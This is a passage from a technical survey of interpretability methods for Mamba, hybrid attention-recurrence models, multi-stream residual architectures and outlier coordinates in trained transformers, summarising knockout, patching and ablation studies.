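Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues judged this hard to do in Mamba, because the convolution and SiLU mix tokens before the recurrence. They instead used a less precise method, replacing one token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hid that token from all later ones at once.

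In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual connections between tokens by setting the hidden attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used 672 facts that all their models answered correctly. Cutting the subject off from the final token in the late-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. All three models therefore seem to move the fact from the subject to the end of the prompt at a similar depth.

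Cutting other connections affected the models differently. GPT-2's answers depended on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", mostly in the earliest layers, while in Mamba these connections mattered in late layers. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, and neither version of Mamba did. Llama 3 and Mistral, two more recent families of transformers, shared a pattern that set them apart from Mamba, so the difference is probably due to the architecture. Mamba-2 has a related quirk, an unusually large step size at boundary tokens such as line breaks, although *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that the circuit behind it is not unique.

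No one has explained why cutting the final token's connection to itself in Mamba-1's last layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before.

The recurrence also allowed a kind of knockout that isn't possible with attention. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels in each layer by how slowly their state decays. Silencing the slowest third had almost the same effect as silencing every channel, while silencing the fastest third did very little. This agrees with the unrolled formula, in which a channel whose state decays quickly can't carry information about the subject across a sentence. An analyst can read these decay rates partly from the trained weights, before running the model on any text.

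### A circuit for choosing a name

Circuits are a harder test than single facts because they require an account of how several components work together. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies Mamba on a task with a known circuit in GPT-2 small. One sentence introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and in the next, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", the only name that appears once. In GPT-2, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes, attention heads called name movers read from the unrepeated name and copy it to the end of the sentence, while other heads lower that name's score.

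Mamba has no heads, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used whole layers as the units of their circuit. The residual stream let them apply path patching between layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, whose input became

$$\text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{\text{corrupted}} .$$

The last term is layer $i$'s output on a sentence with a different name. Automated methods developed for transformers could then estimate how important each connection is. The researchers adapted one of these methods to give a separate score for each token position.

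Layer 39 of the 48 stood out in every analysis. In one, the researchers blocked all layers from moving task information between tokens, then unblocked them one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set of unblocked layers that could do the task. The convolution in layer 39 moved information about each name one position forward, so it entered the recurrence at the token after the name.

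They could also change the model's answer by editing the input to layer 39's recurrence. They averaged this input for each name over many sentences, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence but much less so with the repeated names in the second, so earlier layers must already have encoded the repeated names differently.

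Like GPT-2's name movers, layer 39 takes in the names and writes the answer at the final token. Removing layer 39's connections from all positions except the last lowered the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. But a layer is a much coarser unit than an attention head, and the circuit is incomplete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had not worked out what the earlier layers do to the repeated names, how later layers decode the answer, or why the convolution shifts the names.

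### The work of the short convolution

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason for the shift, based on much smaller models they trained from scratch. The models read a list of letter-number pairs, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then one of the letters, and had to give the number paired with it. Transformers solve this with the two-layer induction mechanism, which first marks each number with the letter before it.

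To locate this step, the researchers corrupted the relevant letter in the list, which made the models fail, and then restored the original activation at a single token in the input to the second layer. In the largest transformer, restoring it at the number brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%. In the largest Mamba, restoring it at the number gave only 5%, but restoring it at the final letter gave 90%, the same as with no corruption, so the first layer had already completed the step.

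That layer could do it because of the convolution. Mamba failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues shrank the convolution to cover only the current token, but learned it once the convolution also covered the previous token. Further interventions inside the layer showed that the convolution links the letter to its number and the recurrence only retrieves the result. The shifted names in layer 39 seem to come from the same mechanism, although nobody has tested this directly.

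Removing the convolution also changed the circuit. On a harder task, where the two halves of a pair need not be adjacent, Mamba could learn without a convolution, and it then used two layers, as a transformer does. A minor component therefore determined which of two algorithms the model learned. An analyst who looked for induction only in the recurrence would have missed it in the standard Mamba. The recurrence is also limited in how much it can retrieve, because the state has a fixed size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how the state and the embedding must both grow with the vocabulary.

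The convolution also complicates the knockout results. Because it runs before the recurrence, some of what token $j$ contributes enters the state at position $j+1$ or later, and setting $\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero does not remove that part. In layer 39 of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's model, a knockout at the name's position would have missed the information about the name, which enters the recurrence one token later. Knockouts based on hidden attention may therefore understate how much a model depends on a token. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain what the convolution does. To block a token completely, an analyst has to intervene before the convolution, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did when they blocked whole layers.

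## Hybrid models that combine attention with recurrence

Mamba and RWKV have no attention, but the leading open models of 2026 are hybrids that use softmax attention in a few layers and recurrence in the rest. Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights from August 2026, consists of 23 repeated groups of four layers, each with three layers of a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet followed by one layer of attention, according to its model card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent design closely related to Gated DeltaNet, and 24 layers of attention, according to its model card. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* describes a smaller Qwen model that keeps the three-to-one pattern but uses sparse attention in every fourth layer, so that each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

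Hybrid models mix attention with recurrence mainly to save memory. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its store, called the KV cache, grows with the text. A recurrent state stays the same size. Using attention in one layer out of four should therefore cut the cache by about 75%, which is the largest saving that *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports for an earlier model built on Kimi Delta Attention.

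Hybrids can also do some things that neither kind of layer does well alone. Steifer (2026) proves this for a small artificial task in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. The model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must output whether the bit at that position differs from the string's parity (1 if the string has an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise). A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing intermediate steps, because the recurrent layer tracks the parity and the attention layers look up the bit. If all stored numbers have fixed precision, a model with only attention needs a number of intermediate steps that grows as a power of the input's length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet fails however many steps it writes, unless its state can hold about as many bits as the string contains. The proof doesn't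 show that training would produce the weights the hybrid needs.

### The delta rule

In linear attention, each head's recurrent state is a matrix $S$. For every token, the head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, much as an ordinary attention head does. It stores the key-value pair by adding the matrix $v k^\top$ to $S$ and retrieves a value by multiplying $S$ by $q$. If two tokens have the same key, a later read returns the sum of their values.

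Gated DeltaNet avoids this with the delta rule. It reads the value already stored under the key, then writes a correction:

$$\hat v_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \hat v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The value $\hat v_t$ is what the scaled-down state returns for the new key, and $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the layer corrects.

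Suppose a text pairs "mango" with "wood" and later with "steel", and that both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal 1. Before the second write, the state returns "wood" for mango's key. The layer adds "steel" minus "wood" under that key, so the next read returns "steel". Linear attention without this correction would return a blend of the two. The write also changes what the state returns for other keys, unless they are at right angles to mango's. Keys in Qwen3.8 have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. If a head stores more pairs than that, some of them will interfere.

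Kimi Delta Attention uses the same rule but gives each coordinate of the key its own decay rate, as Dborin (2026) explains in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*. Language-model agents have also designed variants of DeltaNet. In both human designs, an analyst can still unroll the recurrence into one weight per earlier token, although each weight depends on the keys of all tokens in between.

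### How the query is made

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that a hybrid's attention layers don't handle lookup alone, even though recurrent models are known to be poor at exact recall. Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and asked for one of the values. They first tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, which has the three-to-one layout, and two of IBM's Granite 4.0-H, in which only four of the 40 layers use attention and the rest use Mamba-2.

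To locate the lookup, they cut the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B short after each layer in turn and decoded the answer from the residual stream at that point, which is essentially the logit lens. The score stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer, and then jumped two-thirds of the way to the full model's score. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose gradually with depth.

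An analysis of attention heads alone would find layer 19, which Zeng and colleagues call the reader, but could easily miss the role of the recurrent layers. They also tested those layers, which come in blocks of three between the attention layers. They paired prompts that shared a dictionary, one asking about banana and the other about ginger, and copied one block's output at the last token from the banana run into the ginger run. When they copied the output of the block just before the reader, the model gave banana's value in 99% of the pairs, and the reader's attention moved to banana's entry. Copying any other block's output had no effect.

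Zeng and colleagues call this the address block. It could have affected the lookup through the reader's query or through the keys that the query is compared with. When the query was computed without the block and the keys were left unchanged, the reader selected the right entry on only about half of the prompts. It selected the right entry every time when the keys were computed without the block and the query was left unchanged.

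The information about which word to look up came from the block's recurrent state. The researchers copied the three layers' states from the banana run into the ginger run just before the last token, then had the model process the ginger prompt's own last token. The model again answered about banana 99% of the time. Replacing the block's input at the last token, but not its state, had no effect.

Deleting the address block cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly in the main prompt format because later attention layers recovered the value. A test that only checked whether deleting a component changed the answers would have missed that this block controls the lookup.

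Removing the first block cut accuracy to 1%, but replacing it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately caused no loss on this task. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text prediction from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block must do other things that the dictionary task doesn't measure.

### The same computation in two architectures

The address block also works in a model with a different recurrence. Zeng and colleagues removed the block from the small Granite model, which cut accuracy to 1%, and inserted the one from the small Qwen model. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations but changed neither model's weights. Accuracy returned to 92%. It reached only 28% when they silenced the recurrent part of the inserted block, so the fitted maps alone don't explain the recovery. Moving Granite's block into Qwen gave 95%, compared with 30% for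 no block.

For the larger pair, Qwen's block restored Granite to 94%, but the reverse swap reached only 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model under the same conditions. The larger Granite splits the job between two blocks separated by an attention layer, and the researchers had to run the blocks back to back without that layer.

Size also changes how Qwen3.5 organises the lookup. In the four models with up to nine billion weights, one address block guides all the main readers. In the 27-billion-weight model, copying any single block fails to redirect the answer. Copying five blocks together redirects it in 98% of cases, yet deleting all five leaves accuracy at 100%. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights uses three blocks, and deleting them cuts accuracy to 34%. Zeng and colleagues do not explain this difference.

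These results come from one artificial task with single-word answers, and two model families are a small basis for the suggestion that address blocks are a general property of hybrids. However, a block that still works when moved from Gated DeltaNet to Mamba-2 is much stronger evidence than two circuits that merely look alike.

### What each memory carries

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what a hybrid model keeps from text it has already read. They let a model process a context, erased either its KV cache or its recurrent state, and then gave it the question. Their main models were Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and Mamba side by side within a layer. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

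| Task | Model | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | Qwen3.5-4B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Name the item at a position in a list | Qwen3.5-4B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
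| Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| | Falcon-H1-3B | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The zeros for dictionary lookup seem to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who found the target of the lookup in the recurrent state, but the two teams intervened at different times. Zeng and colleagues copied a state that had already processed the question, so it held the word to look for. Afendulev and colleagues erased memories before the question arrived. The recurrent layers could still process the question and build a query when only the KV cache was left, but keeping only the recurrent state removed the dictionary from the attention layers' memory, so there was nothing to look up.

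Erasing one memory puts a model in a condition it never encounters in training, which could cause some of the failures. To address this, Afendulev and colleagues gave a model the KV cache from one context and the recurrent state from another. Each context had a different dictionary and an instruction to answer in a different language. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer used the dictionary value from the context that supplied the cache and the language from the context that supplied the state.

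The cache contains the language instruction. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B correctly named, in English, the requested language 90% of the time, but it replied in that language only 5% of the time.

The recurrent state seems to retain something closer to the subject of a word list than to the words themselves. After reading a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", a model with only its recurrent state tended to say that "sleep" had been on it. Qwen3.5-4B made this error on 87% of lists, but on only 10% when the missing word was unrelated to the list. The 27-billion-parameter model made it on 29%, no more often than when it had only the KV cache, so the finding may not extend to larger models.

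Across all nine models that Afendulev and colleagues tested, including Kimi Linear, recall from the state alone never exceeded 2%. Style control was less consistent. In the 34-billion Falcon-H1, the cache alone preserved a persona better than the state alone did (0.33 against 0.18), and the mixed memories gave both the expected value and the expected language in only about 72% of cases. The claim that recurrence controls style fits the Qwen models better than the large Falcon ones.

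### Which methods carried over

Many transformer methods worked on a Qwen hybrid without change. Both kinds of layer add their output to the residual stream, so Zeng and colleagues could decode the stream partway through, zero a block's output, patch in its output from another run, and print the reader's attention weights. They used the released models without retraining them. However, Qwen's attention layers gate each head's output, so interpreting their attention weights requires the same caution as interpreting Mamba's hidden attention.

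The analysis had to treat the three layers of the address block as one unit. Copying any single layer had no effect on the answer in either Qwen model, but copying all three nearly always changed it. An automated circuit search that tests components one at a time could therefore miss the block. Circuit tracing would also leave out the block's effect on the query, because it holds attention weights fixed.

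Both teams also had to intervene on recurrent states, which ordinary transformers don't have. Standard software also needs changes. The Qwen3.5 adapter in TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, treats attention as optional in each layer (documented in the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*). The adapter also has to separate the query weights from the gate weights, because Qwen stores them in one double-width matrix.

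Afendulev and colleagues found a more dangerous problem in hybrid model code. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If a researcher restores a state and then feeds in a whole question at once, the software ignores the state and starts from zero without an error message. The experiment then tests a model with no context, and the model's failure can be mistaken for evidence that the state held nothing. To check for this, the researchers compared each model's output scores with the state restored and with the state set to zero. For one model, the difference was exactly zero when they fed in the whole question at once, but reached 12.1 when they fed it in one token at a time.

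## Models with several residual streams

The recurrent and hybrid models in the previous sections kept the transformer's single residual stream, and most of the tools that carried over to them depend on it. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace that stream with several parallel ones, usually four. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two released models that use a constrained form of hyper-connections, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also have four streams, with simpler connections.

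Designers add residual streams because every layer of an ordinary transformer reads the same running sum, so an early layer's output becomes harder to pick out as later layers add theirs. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that four streams with fixed connection weights raised a test model's average benchmark score from 50.9 to 52.5, and that weights that adapt to each token raised it to 54.5.

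### Reading, writing and mixing

For one token, let $X_\ell$ be a table with $n$ rows, where each row is one stream as it enters layer $\ell$. (Attention and the MLP count as separate layers here.) The update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + \left(H^{\text{post}}_\ell\right)^{\!\top} F_\ell\!\left(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\right).$$

The read weights $H^{\text{pre}}$, one per stream, combine the streams into a single vector of ordinary width, which the layer $F$ processes as usual. The write weights $H^{\text{post}}$ add a different multiple of the layer's output to each stream. The matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the old streams with one another. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. In most versions the model computes the weights from the streams, so the weights vary from token to token.

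Mixing matrices multiply together as a token moves through the layers, and a long product of arbitrary matrices can grow or shrink the signal until training fails. *mHC* (2025), which introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, prevents this by requiring

$$H^{\text{res}}_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j H^{\text{res}}_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i H^{\text{res}}_{ij} = 1 .$$

The product of two matrices that meet these conditions also meets them, so mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers the model has. The DeepSeek models produce such a matrix by making the raw entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

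### A two-stream example

Suppose a model has two streams, each only two numbers long, with the values $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A layer with read weights 0.75 and 0.25 receives the input $(3, 0.5)$. Say that it outputs $(2, 0)$, that its write weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and that mixing leaves each stream with 0.9 of itself and 0.1 of the other. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6.6 & 0.2\\ 1.4 & 1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

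If the first number is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog", a logit lens predicts "cat" from the first stream, "dog" from the second, and "cat" from their average, $(4, 1)$. The mHC constraint gives a good reason to decode the average if the model averages its streams before the unembedding matrix. Each column of the mixing matrix sums to one, so mixing never changes the average, and only the layers' outputs do. Decoding the average therefore works like the logit lens in a transformer. But each later layer reads the streams with its own weights instead of reading the average, so this lens can miss information that one stream carries to a particular layer.

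Steering raises a similar problem. If the next layer's read weights are 0.2 and 0.8, a steering vector added to the first stream reaches that layer at a fifth of its strength, but another layer may read it at nearly full strength. Adding the vector to every stream is more predictable. Because the rows of the mixing matrix also sum to one, mixing doesn't change the added vector, though each layer still scales it by the sum of its read weights. Either way, the vector may also change the weights, because the model computes them from the streams.

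The result of ablating a stream is harder to interpret. With read weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the next layer's input is $(2.44, 1.48)$. Of the 2.44, the previous layer's output supplied 0.6 through the first stream and 0.8 through the second. Setting the first stream to zero removes the 0.6 but leaves the 0.8. If an ablation has a small effect, the stream may have carried nothing useful, or another stream may have carried the same information.

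The accounting that path patching relies on does survive. The previous layer wrote a 2 and the next layer received 1.4, so the output arrived multiplied by 0.7. For any layer $u$ and later layer $v$, the update formula gives this factor as

$$w_{u \to v} = H^{\text{pre}}_v\, H^{\text{res}}_{v-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_{u+1} \left(H^{\text{post}}_u\right)^{\!\top} .$$

The factor relating two layers is a single number for each token, because mixing combines streams but never the coordinates within a stream. In an ordinary transformer, this factor is always 1. An analyst who holds the connection weights fixed at their values for the given input can still separate one layer's contribution from the rest, but must compute the factor for each pair of layers.

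### Ablating and rescuing streams

In *Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026), published three months after the mHC design appeared, Peng, Rai and colleagues wrote that most interpretability techniques "implicitly assume a single residual stream". They knew of no public language model with mHC, so they trained one with 781 million weights, 36 layers and four streams. It saw only about 3.2 billion tokens and learned few facts, passing a knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Peng and colleagues therefore couldn't score their interventions by whether the model still gave the right answer. Instead, they used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed.

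The first comparison of the streams used centered kernel alignment, which measures how geometrically similar two sets of activations are. In the middle layers, the four streams fell into two groups of similar streams, and this division faded towards the last layer. Activation patching of one stream at a time had larger effects for streams 0 and 2 than for streams 1 and 3.

The main experiment borrows a method from genetics, in which biologists disable a gene and then restore it to see whether the lost function returns. The researchers ran the model normally, saved the streams and froze the mixing weights. They then set two streams, $i$ and $j$, to zero at one layer, and in a further run restored only stream $i$. The score is the share of the damage that the restoration undid:

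$$\text{Recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with only } j \text{ at zero}}{\text{KL with } i \text{ and } j \text{ at zero}} .$$

Averaged over layers, streams 0 and 2 were largely interchangeable. Restoring stream 0 alone recovered 81%, and stream 2 alone 75%. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar representations, but restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%. A similarity score would not have revealed this difference, and Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable.

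The scores are weaker evidence of duplication than they seem. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two streams that each supplied half of one signal would also give recoveries of 75%. Streams 0 and 2 may therefore share a signal without either holding a full copy. The model is also a poor guide to DeepSeek's, which trained on about ten thousand times as much text.

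### Lenses and dictionaries for several streams

In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) froze OLMo-2, an already trained one-stream transformer with a billion weights, and trained only a set of four-stream connections around its layers. They then applied the logit lens to each stream separately. On prompts with an obvious continuation, the lens showed no specialisation between the streams.

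Ablation results were less uniform. The researchers disabled the connections of one stream at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one changed. Their prompts tested subject-verb agreement, capital cities, set phrases and choosing the unrepeated name. Which stream mattered most depended on the prompt, and there was little sign that any one stream dominated.

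This was an easy case for the lens because OLMo-2 learned its weights with a single stream. All four streams started as copies of that stream, so they began in the format that the unembedding matrix was trained on. In a model trained with several streams from the start, the streams could drift further from that format.

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on all the streams at once instead of picking one. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained a variant called a crosscoder on small four-stream models. It describes all four streams with one shared set of features, each with a separate direction in every stream. They assigned each feature to the stream in which its direction was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the same stream, which was also the one the layers mostly read from and wrote to.

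### How much the streams mix

If the streams barely mix, an analyst can follow each one through the model separately. In the small models that Alimaskina and colleagues studied, the mixing matrices were close to the identity after the first few layers, so each stream passed on almost unchanged. When they retrained the medium-sized model with mixing switched off in five layers out of six, its perplexity on held-out text improved slightly, from 26.22 to 25.93. Oldenburg and colleagues also found that the mixing matrices in some layers drifted towards the identity, and switching mixing off improved their test loss for every number of streams they tried.

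*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 284 billion weights. It does in the second half of the model, where replacing the mixing matrices in layers 22 to 42 with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9%. Doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. But replacing each of these early matrices with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so the early mixing matters but hardly needs to vary with the token. An analyst tracing a signal between streams should therefore be able to use one fixed matrix per layer as a fair approximation.

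The small models relied on one dominant stream, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more than one. Zhao and colleagues computed an effective number of streams for each layer, which is 1 if a single stream has all the weight and 4 if the weight is spread evenly. This number averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. The favoured streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reading in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 in the second. An analyst who followed only the stream that was busiest near the input would miss much of the later computation.

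The less-used streams matter too. When each layer could write only to its two highest-weighted streams, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. When each layer could write to its top three, accuracy was 94.8%.

Training objectives can also give streams different functions. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained document-search models with some streams supporting matching by words and the others matching by meaning. The two groups diverged only in the final layers. Search results improved, and the improvement remained when the researchers turned mixing off.

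The Qwen team left mixing out of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after finding that it added little once the reading and writing were flexible enough. Each stream is therefore a plain sum of what the layers wrote to it. The read weights differ for each coordinate, so a layer's contribution is scaled by a separate factor in each coordinate instead of by a single number. The contributions can still be separated exactly if the weights and the rescaling are held at their values for the input. The Qwen team used this separation to compare a 20-layer, four-stream model with an otherwise identical single-stream model. The first recurrent layer supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention in layer 15 in the four-stream model, compared with 2.0% in the single-stream model. In each of five four-stream models, exactly one stream specialised in carrying the outputs of early layers to distant layers. The extra streams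 made the flow of information easier to see in this case, because a single stream would have combined these long connections with the short ones.

### Attention over earlier layers

Other designs drop the running sum. In attention residuals, a design from the Kimi team, each layer chooses how much to take from every earlier layer. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $\ell$ as

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i ,$$

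where $v_0$ is the token's original vector and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. A softmax makes the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ sum to one. They come from comparing a query, which the layer learns in training, with each earlier output. An ordinary residual stream gives every earlier layer the same weight.

An analyst can decode a layer's input $a_\ell$ with a lens, but that input is no longer a running total that the next layer extends. Each layer makes its own selection from earlier outputs, so information missing from one layer's input can reappear in a later one. However, separating the layers' contributions becomes simpler. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that a standard stream holds earlier outputs only as part of a sum, so a later layer can't pick one out. Attention residuals store each output separately, and the weights $\alpha$ show which layers a given layer drew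 on, much as an attention pattern does for tokens.

Those weights are not always informative. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, examined a version in which layers attend to the cumulative states of earlier layers instead of their separate outputs. In deep layers the weights became nearly even, with the largest at about 0.2. They attribute this to the overlap between the cumulative states, and their own design attends to the change each layer made.

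Storing every output also takes memory, so some models group layers into blocks and keep only the sum for each finished block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose blocks each span four transformer layers, counting attention and the MLP together as one layer. The weights on finished blocks can show which group of four layers a later layer drew on, but not which layer within the group.

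## Whether individual coordinates and neurons carry meaning

Lenses, probes and steering vectors work with whole vectors or with directions in them, whether a model has one residual stream or four. Researchers sometimes try instead to work out what a single number stands for, such as coordinate 412 of the stream or neuron 412 of an MLP layer. The architecture gives a reason to expect that a single neuron stands for something, but no reason to expect it of a single coordinate.

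### What a rotation changes

Suppose a stream has four coordinates and holds $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ at some token. A rotation can turn this vector into $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, which has the same length. A layer that read the first coordinate with weights $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ now needs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and it receives 10 either way. Adjusting the other matrices to match keeps the model's outputs the same. The rotation spreads the information from the first coordinate across all four without changing what the model computes, so its original position was arbitrary.

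The same trick fails on MLP neurons. ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns two neurons that hold $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The next matrix then receives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, and no single change to that matrix can correct for this on every input.

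Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved a general version of this while studying the algorithms that train networks. A fixed function $\varphi$ that acts on each number separately, and gives the same result before or after any rotation, must be linear. The reason is short. Rotating $(a, 0)$ by an angle $\theta$ gives $(a\cos\theta, a\sin\theta)$. If the order of the two steps makes no difference, then

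$$\varphi(a\cos\theta) = \varphi(a)\cos\theta \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

and only a straight line through zero satisfies that. Any nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time therefore fixes a set of axes.

### Why trained streams have outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers, contrary to what the rotation argument suggests, certain coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights and a stream 1,280 numbers wide. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of test text.

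They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The means are taken over the coordinates of one token's vector, and $\mu$ is the average coordinate. Numbers drawn from a bell curve score 3. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction roughly follow a bell curve, as do those of a sum of such vectors, so a stream with no special coordinates should score about 3. If one coordinate is far larger than all the others, the score rises towards the number of coordinates in the stream. The trained model's activations scored far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

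Elhage and colleagues tested whether normalisation causes the outliers, because the usual version subtracts the average and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model without either step, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. They also tested rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers in the same coordinate. Rotating all the matrices of the model without normalisation barely changed its loss. Another model, trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, learned as well as an ordinary model. Its stream scored almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers compute. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished and the model still learned as well, so it doesn't need them.

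That left Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this reduces the gradient to its signs. Leaving aside the learning rate, a gradient of $(1, 0)$ gives a step of $(1, 0)$, with length 1. The same gradient rotated by 45 degrees is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and gives a step of $(1, 1)$, with length 1.41. Under plain gradient descent, the step would rotate with the gradient and keep its length. The example shows that Adam depends on the axes, but it doesn't explain why some coordinates then grow so large.

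Elhage and colleagues had not tried another training algorithm, but later experiments compared Adam with gradient descent. In a model with 12 million weights trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis passed 100 under Adam and stayed near 3 under gradient descent with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same difference in a GPT-2 with 130 million weights. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, and between 3 and 5 with gradient descent and eight times as many steps.

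Kaul and colleagues then built OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They combined it with a softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the two changes lowered kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 at every token after the first, and perplexity was no worse (13.3 with the changes, 13.4 without).

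Adam isn't the only cause. With OrthoAdam in place, the small model's kurtosis went back up from 3 to 381 when normalisation had a separate learned scale for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues found outliers even without those scales, but they were training with Adam, so their experiment doesn't rule out the scales as another cause. Going back to the ordinary softmax also raised kurtosis, to 323. In a longer run, most of that excess was at the first token of the text, where heads tend to put their attention when they have nothing to look up.

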